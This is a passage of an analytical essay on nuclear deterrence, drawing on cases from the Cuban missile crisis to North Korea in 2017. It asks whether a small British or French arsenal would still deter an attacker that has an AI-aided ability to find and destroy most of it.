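| Kahn, 1960 | 10–60 million deaths | A price Americans said they would pay to defend Europe |
| Pipes, 1977 | 30 million deaths | A loss the Soviet Union could absorb |

Of these, only Bundy's threshold concerns a government that is free to leave its opponent alone. Pipes's figure has the same weakness as Quinlan's because it comes from a war that Germany started. Kahn's respondents were imagining what to do after an attack on an ally. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) treated deterring a direct attack separately from using strategic threats against other extreme provocations.

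Bundy's claim is about a decision that would certainly bring a bomb down on a city, but leaders usually face only a chance of one. His evidence was mainly his own experience of government, although at least one colleague seems to have shared his view. According to Deborah Shapley's biography *Promise and Power*, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, decided privately during the Cuban missile crisis that one Soviet warhead on one American city was unacceptable. In public, he later required the ability to destroy a large share of the Soviet population. A government may plan to inflict far more damage than its own ministers would accept because it wants a margin for error.

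### Missiles that an air strike on Cuba might have missed

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy's advisers argued over whether to bomb them or blockade the island. According to the official notes of his meeting on 21 October, published as Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), planners assumed that about 48 missiles were on the island but had found only about 30. They estimated that 8 to 12 were ready to fire at a few hours' notice. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that the best he could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles.

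On these figures, the raid would have destroyed 27 missiles and left 21, most of them not yet ready. If the Americans had found all the ready missiles and had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, about one would have survived on average, and there would have been a 57 to 72 per cent chance that at least one survived. The crew of a surviving missile would still have needed time to fire it while more aircraft attacked, so the chance of a launch would have been lower.

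Kennedy may have understood the odds differently. CIA director John McCone, who joined the meeting late, kept his own record, *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (1962). He wrote that McNamara and Taylor could give no absolute assurance of destroying all the missiles and "indicated a 90 per cent probability". This sounds like a 10 per cent risk of missing at least one missile, not a risk of well over half. The Joint Chiefs used the figure just as loosely that afternoon. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, when one of them asked about the chances of "getting the known targets", the air force chief answered "90 percent".

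Kennedy chose the blockade, but his advisers' stated objections to an air strike were mostly about other things. Robert Kennedy called it "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" and feared the Soviet response could lead to general nuclear war. JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) records McNamara arguing the day before that a blockade would cause the least trouble with allies, avoid a surprise attack contrary to American tradition, suit a leader of the free world and be less likely to provoke Soviet escalation. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, worried that killing Soviet technicians would force the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to respond in kind. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Gilpatric saw "no sure way of limiting conflict" after that.

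The Soviet Union could also have used more than the missiles in Cuba. It had a few dozen long-range missiles and more than a hundred bombers at home, and it could have moved against West Berlin. The crisis therefore cannot show whether a dozen missiles alone would have been enough to deter the United States. Even so, some of Kennedy's advisers were willing to risk retaliation. The Joint Chiefs favoured an air strike, and Taylor wanted it the next morning without warning. Kennedy ordered the air force to be ready to carry it out at any time that week.

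The raid would have been riskier than anyone in the room knew. McNamara and both generals thought an air strike would inevitably lead to an invasion, and Soviet troops in Cuba also had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that could have destroyed an invasion force. The Americans had not identified these weapons.

Kennedy had a better opportunity to disarm the Soviet Union a year earlier. In late 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only four long-range missiles in place, all on low alert at one site. The United States had 185, and more than 3,400 deliverable nuclear bombs, according to The American Prospect (1994). Here too, Soviet bombers and medium-range missiles added to the threat, because they could have devastated Western Europe.

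### American plans to stop China's bomb

In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied how to destroy China's nuclear plants before it could build a weapon. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), which reconstructs the debate from declassified files, recounts that Kennedy would think out loud about sending an anonymous aeroplane to "take out the Chinese facilities". An adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

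Some officials also feared what China could do later. The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* reports a Pentagon office's warning that Americans would have to think of "a possible 100 million deaths" whenever a serious conflict with China threatened. According to the National Security Archive, the State Department expected a Chinese bomb to have military value as a deterrent against attacks on China's territory. So there was a strong case for attacking early, before China could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

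*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reports that in April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed measures against China, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants. A year later Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined four ways of attacking without nuclear weapons. He concluded that American bombers would need too many sorties to destroy the targets completely, and that Taiwan's air force was not capable of the raid. The United States had no agents in China who could carry out sabotage. A hundred commandos dropped from Taiwan could badly damage a plant but not destroy it.

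Johnson's main objection was that the United States might not know where all the targets were. The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* (1963) had admitted that the gaps in American information "remain substantial". Johnson thought that the uranium plant at Lanzhou was unfinished and might never be completed, but it had already produced its first highly enriched uranium. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and learned that it had used uranium only from the debris of the October 1964 test.

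He also thought that a successful attack would delay China's nuclear program by only four or five years, after which China would probably build underground. China might retaliate with conventional forces against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. Other governments would condemn an unprovoked attack, and some critics would call it racist. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson agreed with his advisers that it was better to let the test happen than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Later that month, the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action. The presidential election was only weeks away, and Johnson was running on a peace platform.

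Bundy was the main White House official working on ways to stop China's programme, and he was still attracted to using force after Robert Johnson argued against it. In 1988 he dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The declassified plans contradict this, which is a reason to be careful with his 1969 account of how leaders think but does not refute that account. He could consistently believe both that a single nuclear explosion in an American city would be a catastrophe and that the United States should act before China could cause one.

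After the test, George Rathjens, an arms control official, criticised Johnson's study for underestimating the danger. He argued that losing two or three top cities would devastate the United States far more than it would China. Rathjens, too, thought that Johnson had given too little weight to the benefits of destroying China's programme. A state that is unwilling to lose even a few cities can therefore have a reason to strike a new nuclear state early, as well as a reason not to attack an established one.

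### Soviet threats against China in 1969

By 1969 China had only a few nuclear weapons. The CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten DF-2 missiles and a handful of bombers, and the missiles could reach cities in the Soviet Far East but not Moscow. In 1968 Mao had told an Australian visitor that China "cannot be counted as a nuclear country". *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010), which draws on Chinese, Russian and American sources, describes an arsenal that a capable opponent could have destroyed in a first strike.

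On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Mao wanted to deter further Soviet pressure, but the Soviet Union took the attack as a sign of aggression and struck back on 15 March. It then combined offers of talks with nuclear threats, at first in radio broadcasts and newspapers. China dismissed these threats. In the summer, Soviet bombers practised strikes on Chinese nuclear sites, and Soviet officials began asking foreign governments how they would react to a real attack. Over lunch in Washington on 18 August, a Soviet diplomat asked a State Department official "point blank" what the United States would do.

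On 27 August the director of the CIA told the press about the Soviet inquiries, and China immediately ordered preparations for war. In September it agreed to talks. In October its leaders left Beijing, and Lin Biao, the defence minister, put the country's nuclear missiles on alert for the only time in its history.

The Soviet Union never attacked, but Chinese nuclear weapons were probably not the main reason. Most Soviet military specialists thought China's arsenal could not survive a first strike and were much more worried about its army. China had about 59 divisions along the border, and its leaders promised that an attack on its nuclear sites would start a long "people's war". Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected to the United States, wrote that the Politburo was terrified of millions of Chinese invading Soviet territory. By his account, Defence Minister Andrei Grechko proposed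 unrestricted use of nuclear weapons to remove the Chinese threat for good. General Nikolai Ogarkov replied that a massive attack would mean world war, while a few weapons would "hardly annihilate" a country of China's size.

American analysts included nuclear retaliation among the risks of a Soviet attack on China. The State Department doubted that Soviet leaders could be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon, and the CIA thought this uncertainty would trouble them even if they attacked only with conventional bombs. These were American guesses about Soviet thinking, and they do not show that anyone in the Politburo gave the same reason.

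Gerson finds no evidence that the Soviet Union ever seriously considered a nuclear strike. He thinks it made the threats to force China into negotiations, in which case they succeeded. If he is right, neither China's missiles nor its army deterred a nuclear attack in 1969, because none was planned.

### North Korea in 1994 and 2017

In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for about five or six bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. American intelligence thought the country might already have one or two bombs, but it had never tested one and had no missile that could reach the United States. William Perry, the defence secretary, had the Pentagon prepare an air strike on the site. He and his aide Ashton Carter later wrote that they had been highly confident of destroying the reactor without spreading radioactivity.

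They feared a conventional war. North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces near the border, many within range of Seoul. In May, commanders told President Bill Clinton that the first 90 days of a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties, according to *The Two Koreas*, a history by the journalist Don Oberdorfer. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, opposed a strike. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and opened the way to an agreement that froze the reactor.

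The nuclear danger was more serious in 2017. North Korea tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb in September and launched three intercontinental-range missiles that year. Independent analysts thought it had between 10 and 20 assembled warheads. It had not shown that a warhead could survive re-entry after a full-range flight, so it might have been able to land a few on the American mainland or none. It could more easily have hit South Korea and Japan.

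American officials were unusually frank about which losses mattered to them. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in July that he found it unimaginable to allow North Korea the ability to land a nuclear weapon on Denver. In August Senator Lindsey Graham said President Donald Trump had told him that if thousands died in a war to stop the missiles, they would die "over there" and not in America. Dunford's remark fits Bundy's threshold of one city, but Dunford was explaining why the United States might have to attack. Like Rathjens, he saw a small future threat as a reason to consider acting before it was complete.

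The United States had many other reasons not to attack. Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, said a war would be "tragic on an unbelievable scale". The Congressional Research Service estimated that between 30,000 and 300,000 people could die in the first days even if North Korea used only conventional weapons. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, insisted nobody could take military action on the peninsula without his country's consent. By early 2018 the two Koreas were talking, and Trump had agreed to meet North Korea's leader.

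### What these cases cannot prove

| Case | Nuclear weapons that could have hit the stronger state | Other reasons for it to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | 8–12 ready missiles, and the main Soviet force | Allies, tradition, Soviet moves elsewhere |
| China, 1963–64 | None | Missed targets, political cost, retaliation against Taiwan |
| China, 1969 | Fewer than ten missiles and a few bombers | A long war against the Chinese army |
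| North Korea, 1994 | None | A conventional war in Korea |
| North Korea, 2017 | A few at most | A conventional war in Korea, South Korean opposition |

The United States did not attack China in 1964 or North Korea in 1994, although neither could have landed one nuclear weapon on American soil. Other reasons were enough to prevent an attack in those two cases, and they may have been enough in the other three. The middle column therefore does not show that the arsenals listed there deterred an attack.

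The cases also don't show how a leader would respond to a very small risk. Kennedy's generals told him they could destroy at most 90 per cent of the known missiles in Cuba, and the American planners who considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964 did not know where all their targets were. Nobody in these crises could promise a 99 per cent chance of destroying everything, as advisers to an attacker with an AI advantage might. The stakes were also fairly low, because in each case the stronger state could live with the outcome if it did nothing. The United States has lived with a nuclear-armed China for more than sixty years.

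Risks that leaders accepted are more informative than risks they avoided, because they show that a leader would tolerate at least that much. The clearest example is Kennedy's blockade of Cuba. He later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had thought the odds of the Soviet Union going all the way to war were between one in three and even. If he believed this at the time, he accepted a large chance of losing many American cities in order to remove missiles that added only modestly to the existing Soviet threat. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders will not risk even one city. But Kennedy could have relaxed or ended the blockade at any stage, and leaders may accept far more danger in steps they think they can control than in a single irreversible step such as a first strike.

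### Whether an AI lead would make an attacker more tolerant

No state has yet had the lead that an AI-advantaged attacker would have, so any account of how such a lead would change a government's tolerance for loss is speculation. The most plausible reasons to expect a change are the type of regime, a war already under way, fear of losing the lead, better civil defence and an economy that machines could rebuild.

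A dictator might care less about his citizens' deaths because he does not have to face voters. In 1957 Mao told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and the world would become socialist. But when he feared an attack in October 1969, he left for Wuhan, warning that one atomic bomb on Beijing would kill many of the assembled leaders. He was more cautious in 1969 than his earlier remark suggested, but he might have been less cautious as an attacker with a large advantage.

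A war already under way could matter more than the type of regime. In peacetime, an attacker compares the retaliation it might suffer with not attacking and losing nothing. In a war, it may expect the other side to use nuclear weapons anyway. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that an opponent will soon fire 40 warheads, and that a first strike would leave the opponent with four on average. It then expects to face an average of 20 warheads if it waits and four if it attacks. Striking first looks like a way to save cities, so the prospect of four surviving warheads no longer deters it.

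Fear of losing its lead could also make a government accept losses it would otherwise refuse. If it expected its rival to catch up in a year, it might see a brief chance to secure its position permanently. The United States had such a chance with China in 1964 and did not take it. A state that expected its lead to grow would instead have reason to wait, because better sensors and interceptors would reduce the risk of retaliation.

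Civil defence could reduce deaths without changing how much a government values lives. A 1979 congressional study, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, compared estimates for a large American attack on Soviet military and economic targets. In these estimates, 20 to 40 per cent of the Soviet population would die if people stayed where they were, compared with 9 to 14 per cent if they had left the cities beforehand. AI could help to plan an evacuation and build shelters, but evacuating cities is very hard to combine with a surprise attack because it would give the victim days of warning to disperse its weapons.

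Automation might make recovery easier. The same study concluded, according to Atomic Archive, that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favourable conditions, but that they would have to organise themselves and would lack some important skills because city dwellers were more likely to die. AI systems might supply the organisation and skills, and robots might do much of the rebuilding. This would reduce the economic part of D in Gallois's inequality, but less so if the economy relied on a few chip factories, data centres and power stations, because a small state could aim its last warheads at those.

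The best reply to the argument about automation is that leaders and their populations would still live in cities. Even a government that could replace every factory in Chicago or Shanghai within two years could not replace the people killed. Bundy's claim was about how politicians would regard the destruction of a city, and lost output was probably a small part of what they dreaded. Leaders could retreat to bunkers before attacking, but most of the people whose support or obedience they needed could not. Automation would probably weaken deterrence less than a war or a fear of imminent defeat would.

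### Between one city and ten

A serious chance of losing one to three large cities would probably deter an attacker that is free to wait and has only a limited prize to gain. McNamara's private judgement, Rathjens's warning and Dunford's remark about Denver all support that range. Kennedy's blockade is the main evidence for a higher number, although he never had to decide whether to launch a first strike against such a small force.

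For a larger prize, such as control of a region, about ten cities is a safer estimate. Losing ten cities might mean about 10 million deaths, the bottom of the range that Kahn's respondents gave for the defence of Europe. In 1978, British ministers thought that the ability to destroy fewer than ten Soviet cities might be enough to deter. An attacker that expected defeat or nuclear attack if it waited, or permanent supremacy if it won, might accept several times as much damage. Britain and France may be unable to threaten enough cities to deter such an attacker.

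The relevant number is therefore usually between one and ten cities. At one megaton per city, as in Bundy's example of a hydrogen bomb, this would take one to ten warheads. Britain would need about 46 of its 100-kiloton warheads to do as much damage to ten cities, though a leader might count a city as lost if just one exploded over its centre.

This range applies only if the attacker sees at least about a one-in-ten chance of losing the cities and believes that the smaller state would fire whatever it had left. One in ten is the lower of the two risks that Kennedy might have understood from his generals, and there is almost no historical evidence about smaller risks.

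## Whether a nearly disarmed state would fire its last weapons

Suppose an attacker has destroyed nearly all of a small state's nuclear weapons but left its cities alone. The state still has one missile submarine or a handful of missile trucks. The attacker has kept many warheads in reserve and warns that it will use them on the cities if the state fires. If the government fires, it can destroy a few of the attacker's cities, but it will probably lose its own. If it surrenders, most of its people will live. Firing can't undo the first strike, so a government that cares mainly about its people's lives has a strong reason to surrender.

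The attacker would not need a large reserve to make this threat. Hoell cites a secret British study from 1955, the Strath Report, which suggested that ten thermonuclear weapons could eliminate Britain.

The usual reasons for retaliating are also weak. Punishment would fall mostly on people who had no part in the attack. A few warheads could not destroy the attacker's remaining forces, and once the state had fired them it would have nothing left to deter the next attack. Henry Kissinger, recalling his 1969 review of American strategy, asked who would take moral responsibility for recommending the mass extermination of civilians if deterrence failed. He was writing about a country with thousands of weapons, which could have fired some and kept others to deter further attacks.

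The government could also refuse to surrender but hold its fire, threatening to use its last weapons only if the enemy attacked its cities or invaded. A hidden submarine might sustain that threat for weeks or months, but the attacker would keep hunting for it. Hoell quotes the political scientist Stephen Cimbala, who argues that a state with a minimum deterrent would lack the surviving weapons, control systems and infrastructure to support its bargaining position after an attack. Cimbala had in mind an American force of several hundred weapons, and Hoell thinks the point applies even more strongly to Britain and France. Still, an attacker that expected a stand-off would have less reason to strike than one that expected a surrender.

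### Automatic reprisal and the single blow

Gallois wanted massive reprisal to follow an attack almost automatically, so that the government would never consider surrender. He argued that a superpower could give up an ally or a distant territory and carry on, but any serious attack on France would put the whole country at stake.

This reasoning assumes that French leaders would see the attack as the end of France, and that someone with authority would be alive and able to reach the submarines. A disarming strike that spared the cities would undermine the first assumption. Nearly all of France's people would be alive, and the country would still have its independence to give up. Its president would have to choose whether to fire, unless France had automated the decision, as some have proposed for nuclear forces.

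Lucien Poirier was more concerned with how a small state should fire. He argued that its threat could deter only if the enemy knew it would suffer the damage all at once. If the small state fired one weapon at a time, the enemy could absorb each loss, retaliate and offer terms again, and the small state would run out of weapons first.

Firing all of a submarine's missiles at once has practical advantages. In memorandum 80/23, the Ministry of Defence warned that a submarine's first launches might reveal its position, and that the enemy could then attack it before it fired the rest. Polaris submarines could launch all their missiles within a few minutes. A single salvo also requires only one order to reach the submarine, whereas separate strikes would require repeated contact with a crew trying to stay hidden.

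But firing all its remaining weapons at once leaves the state with nothing that might protect the cities the attacker has spared. A threat to do this is more frightening but also harder to believe. Some in France replied that Moscow might not destroy the country even after such a strike, because an attacker would not destroy what it hoped to capture. That is plausible if the attacker wants territory and industry and has suffered little damage, but much less so if it has just lost several cities or if its aim was to eliminate a rival, as it might be in an American strike on China.

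### A threat that leaves something to chance

A threat can deter even if the government making it would not choose to carry it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described threats in which the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. The message is "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure". The uncertainty could come from an accident, a false alarm, panic or a misunderstanding. Schelling's ideal version was a small box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day and start a total war if it stopped on the wrong number. The threatener could not switch it off, but the enemy could end the danger by meeting the demands.

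Schelling applied the idea to an imagined case in which a European country with a modest nuclear force orders the Soviet Union out of Hungary. The Soviets ignore its threat of terrible damage because it cannot persuasively commit itself to something so suicidal. So the country sends one nuclear missile a day over the Soviet Union, each with a device that sets it off at random unless it is shot down first. Some might explode over cities, some over empty land and some not at all. Each launch requires the country to accept another day of risk rather than certain destruction.

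A British submarine could not do this for long. Its eight missiles would last eight days, and the first launch might reveal its position. But a disarming strike would itself create some of Schelling's uncertainty. An attacker that left the victim's communications working would allow the government to order a reprisal, while cutting them to delay retaliation would also cut off the only people who could order the crews to hold their fire.

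Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the government would order its surviving submarine to fire, and a 10 per cent chance that the crew would fire if no order came. The overall chance of firing is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19 per cent, almost double what it would be if the government had perfect control.

The risk of a mistaken launch helps deter an attack only if the state's crews can fire without new instructions. A Chinese missile crew whose warhead is still in storage can't start a nuclear war by mistake. Confusion can also help the attacker, since a crew that has lost contact with its government might do nothing.

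### Britain's sealed letters

Each British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the four missile submarines, and each boat keeps its letter in a safe inside another safe. According to Forces News, the letters contain instructions for what to do if a nuclear attack has obliterated Britain and killed everyone in authority. The reported options are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use the commander's own judgement, or to put the submarine under American or Australian command.

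Even this list is unofficial. The Ministry of Defence told a newsletter that it held no information about the options, Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*. James Callaghan is the only former prime minister to have discussed the choice publicly, according to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics*. He favoured firing, but only reluctantly and as a last resort.

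The letters allow a government to retaliate after its members have been killed. They work only if the commander can tell that Britain has been destroyed and the crew obeys a prime minister who is probably dead. The best-known reported sign of Britain's destruction is the silence of BBC Radio 4's long-wave broadcasts, according to the military history blog Naval Gazing (2026). The prime minister who wrote the letter may also have left office, because nobody can replace the letters while a submarine is on patrol. Tony Blair was irritated to find in 1997 that one submarine at sea still carried John Major's letter. On a patrol as long as HMS *Vengeance*'s in 2026, a crew could carry a former prime minister's orders for seven months.

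If a careful disarming strike spared London, the prime minister would be alive and the radio would still be on, so the submarine's commander would have no reason to open the safe that holds the letters. The decision to retaliate would belong to the prime minister, who would still have a country to lose. An attacker that expected the prime minister to surrender would have good reason to keep him or her alive and able to reach the submarine. As publicly described, the letters work well against an attack that destroys the government but poorly against one that leaves it in place.

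### When a weak force suggests a weak will

Memorandum 80/23 warned that Soviet leaders might judge a country's resolve by the weapons it bought. If its force had only a modest chance of doing intolerable damage, they might conclude that there was only a modest chance the country would dare to use it.

The memorandum used similar reasoning to explain why Britain needed strategic weapons, meaning those able to do massive damage to the Soviet Union itself. If Britain had only smaller nuclear weapons, an aggressor could respond to their use with strategic ones without risking strategic retaliation. Both sides would know this, so the aggressor could be confident that Britain's weapons were "most unlikely to be used". A nearly disarmed state would be in much the same position, because the attacker could respond to any use of the state's last few warheads with far greater destruction.

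In Gallois's inequality, p is the chance of retaliation. It can be split into two parts:

p = a × w

Here a is the chance that at least one warhead would arrive if the government ordered retaliation, and w is the chance that it would give the order. If the attacker thinks the government's will to fire is independent of its capability, p falls in proportion to a. If the attacker infers will from capability, w falls along with a. The table compares the two cases, with w fixed at 80 per cent in the first and equal to a in the second.

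| Chance that a warhead arrives if the government fires | Chance of retaliation if will stays at 80% | Chance of retaliation if will falls equally |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 64% |
| 40% | 32% | 16% |
| 20% | 16% | 4% |
| 10% | 8% | 1% |

The historical cases suggested that an attacker is deterred only if it sees at least about a one-in-ten chance of losing cities. The chance of retaliation drops below that level when a falls to about 13 per cent if the will to retaliate stays fixed, or to about 32 per cent if the will falls along with a.

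How much a state's willingness to fire actually declines would depend on how its weapons survive. A British submarine that escapes keeps all 40 of its warheads, while 40 separate trucks, each with a 90 per cent risk of destruction, would probably be reduced to about four. Firing four warheads could bring the same punishment as firing 40 while doing a tenth of the damage. Hunting for the weapons therefore reduces a state's willingness to fire more when they are scattered than when they are on one submarine. Good interceptors reduce it in both cases, because neither government would expect many warheads to get through.

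Skeffington and Stirrup quote Quinlan's view that "even a modest chance of a huge penalty" can deter. This fits the memorandum only if the chance is still modest after the enemy has accounted for doubts about whether the state would fire. For a nearly disarmed state, the chance might be smaller than that, and the penalty might not be huge.

### An attack that kills few civilians

A government that had lost millions of people to fallout might feel it had little left to protect, or might face overwhelming demands for revenge. An attack with accurate, low-yield weapons could kill far fewer people, leaving the victim with more to lose by firing back. Such an attack would also be easier for the aggressor's leaders to contemplate and to defend to other governments. An aggressor that expected the victim to hold its fire would have another reason to strike.

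The deaths could be even lower in Britain's case, because sinking a submarine at sea might kill only its crew. If the attacker used torpedoes at sea and conventional missiles against the submarines in port, the prime minister would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. If China kept its no-first-use promise, it could not answer a wholly conventional disarming strike with nuclear weapons.

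Small explosions also weaken the French argument that nobody could mistake an attack on the Plateau d'Albion silos for a limited one. A precise strike today might look limited, and the attacker would certainly call it limited.

However, an attempt to disarm a state threatens its existence even if it kills nobody. The attacker would hardly take such a risk unless it wanted to impose something afterwards, and the victim could no longer refuse. The victim's cities would be safe only as long as the attacker kept its promise to spare them. Quinlan defined an existential threat as a threat to things so central to what a society is that it can't accept losing them. Self-government would be one of those things, and memorandum 80/23 referred to Britain's "survival in freedom", not merely its survival.

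This objection makes surrender far from certain, but it doesn't show that a government would fire. People can value their independence and still prefer occupation to death. Denmark, Gallois's own example, surrendered to Germany within hours in April 1940. Reprisal is most likely if the victim expects the attacker to kill or enslave its people anyway, and least likely if the attacker offers tolerable terms and has a record of keeping its word.

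### What the attacker believes

What the victim would actually do matters enormously once an attack has happened, but only the attacker's expectation can prevent one.

| | Attacker expects reprisal | Attacker expects surrender |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim would fire** | No attack | Attack, and both sides lose cities |
| **Victim would surrender** | No attack | Attack succeeds |

The table assumes that the expected damage is greater than the prize. Deterrence depends on whether the enemy believes the government would fire, even if the government has secretly decided to surrender. Hoell warns that, without American protection, adversaries might mistakenly think that small national forces are vulnerable to a first strike, but he still thinks such forces would create enough uncertainty to have some deterrent value.

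Quinlan thought that resolve was harder to convey than strength. In his view, deterrence failed over Korea in 1950, Cuba in 1962, the Falklands in 1982 and Kuwait in 1990 because the aggressors had not understood what the other side would refuse to accept. In most if not all of these cases, the defending side clearly had the power to reverse the aggression. He thought that states best convey what they will not accept through their behaviour over many years. An attacker has no such behaviour to study in this case, because no state has ever had to decide whether to retaliate after losing most of its nuclear weapons.

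Governments mostly respond by saying little. A defence minister told Parliament in 1983 that no official publication defined when Britain would use its deterrent (Hansard 1983). Skeffington and Stirrup explain that publishing exact conditions could show an enemy how to avoid triggering a response, and could start a public argument that weakened the government's resolve. France avoided building shelters for its population, partly because they might suggest that its leaders doubted their own deterrent. Shelters might instead have made the deterrent more credible, by making a French reprisal look less suicidal.

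An AI lead would help an attacker less in predicting whether the state would fire than in finding its submarines. It might help the attacker intercept ministers' messages or analyse their past decisions, but not read a handwritten letter in a submarine's safe. It also could not reveal what a prime minister would do in a situation he or she had never faced.

A cautious attacker should assume at least an even chance that Britain or France would fire a surviving submarine's missiles after a nuclear attack on its territory. It could reasonably assume a much lower chance after a conventional attack that killed few civilians and came with an offer of terms. Both are judgements about how people would act under extraordinary pressure, and the attacker could not test them without attacking.

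## What a small arsenal still deters when most of it would be lost

Analysts disagree about how a small arsenal loses its deterrent value as an enemy gets better at destroying it. Some think the value disappears once the arsenal can no longer do a set amount of damage. Others think it shrinks in proportion to the damage the attacker expects to suffer. Still others think it holds until the attacker is nearly certain of escaping retaliation, then collapses.

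### Three accounts of the decline

The threshold account is common among critics of minimum deterrence. In 1962 Robert McNamara called limited national nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". James Schlesinger, a former US defense secretary, and the strategist Keith Payne led a 2013 study critical of minimum deterrence, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2024). In *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, Lyons (2026) similarly argues that an American force able only to retaliate lacks the depth to stay credible under several strains at once.

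Stephen Cimbala gives good reasons to expect a small force to fail suddenly. As Hoell quotes him, its owner would aim it mostly at cities, so it could not attack enemy forces to limit further damage, and a single limited salvo would use up its reserve. But Cimbala also argues that nobody can determine exactly how many weapons are enough, because deterrence depends on the adversary's perceptions. This is as much a problem for anyone who names a level below which deterrence stops as it is for minimum deterrence.

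The damage needed to deter Russia may be greater than British and French planners have assumed. Hoell thinks Russia's tolerance for casualties in Ukraine shows that Moscow might accept the destruction of its social and economic centres. These casualties are better evidence than Soviet losses in the Second World War, because Russia started the war in Ukraine and could have stopped. But it lost those soldiers over several years, and no Russian leader has had to choose a course that might destroy several Russian cities within hours.

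Gallois's reasoning implies that there is no minimum level of expected damage below which a force stops deterring. If an attacker halves the damage it expects from retaliation, the force still deters it from seeking prizes up to half as valuable as before. This expected-loss account usefully ties the value of the force to what the attacker wants, but few governments would treat a small chance of catastrophe as equal to a small, certain loss.

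On the uncertainty account, a small arsenal can deter an attack even if retaliation is unlikely. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, argued that a government thinking of attacking a nuclear state considers what might happen to it as well as what probably would. Avery Goldstein applied similar reasoning to China, Britain and France, arguing that the weaker state only has to convince the attacker that retaliation is possible.

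Scholars often group Robert Jervis with Waltz and Goldstein. According to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, Jervis considered American nuclear strategy illogical, since superiority in warheads should not matter once each side has a secure second strike. But this argument assumes a secure second strike, which near-perfect counterforce would remove. Waltz and Goldstein's reasoning is more useful here because it can also apply to a force that might not survive.

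### One submarine and a 5 per cent doubt

Suppose Britain has one submarine at sea with 40 warheads. The attacker believes that the boat has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, that interceptors would stop 90 per cent of its warheads, and that there is an even chance the British government would fire. If every warhead that arrives counts as one strike on a city, the attacker expects

40 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.2 city strikes

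By Gallois's rule, an attack pays if the prize is worth more than a fifth of a city strike. Now suppose the attacker also sees a 5 per cent chance that its tracking and its defences would both fail. In that case the submarine would survive, and all 40 warheads would arrive if Britain fired them. The expected damage becomes

0.05 × 40 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 1.2 city strikes

The attacker's gain now has to be six times as large to justify an attack. Of the 1.2 expected strikes, 1.0 comes from the chance of a joint failure, so the attacker's doubt about its own systems accounts for more than four-fifths of the deterrence.

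The share of deterrence that comes from the doubt depends on how Britain aims its warheads. If it spread the 40 warheads over nine cities, and the attacker counted a city as lost when a single warhead got through, the attacker would expect to lose about 0.17 cities without the doubt and 0.39 with it. The doubt would then supply a little under three-fifths of the deterrence.

The more an attacker values the prize, the more doubt it takes to deter it. If each warhead again counts as one strike, the attacker must see a 4 per cent chance of joint failure to be deterred when the prize is worth one city strike, 9 per cent when it is worth two, and 49 per cent when it is worth ten. A small doubt can protect Britain from an attacker with modest aims, but no realistic doubt about its own systems would deter an attacker that valued victory as highly as ten cities.

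The next table shows results for the same submarine as the attacker improves. Under the threshold account, deterrence depends on the chance that ten or more warheads arrive. Under the expected-loss account, it depends on the average number of strikes, and under the uncertainty account, it depends on the chance that any warhead arrives.

| Boat's chance of escape | Warheads stopped | Chance of joint failure | Chance that ten or more arrive | Average city strikes | Chance that any arrive |
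|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 5% | 45% | 18 | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 26% | 5.8 | 26% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.0 | 3% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The chance of a crippling reprisal falls by nine-tenths between the second and third rows, which is the sudden loss the threshold account predicts. The attacker becomes ten times better at both hunting and interception between the third and fourth rows, yet the average number of retaliatory strikes hardly changes. That average falls close to zero only in the last row, where the attacker has almost no doubt about its systems.

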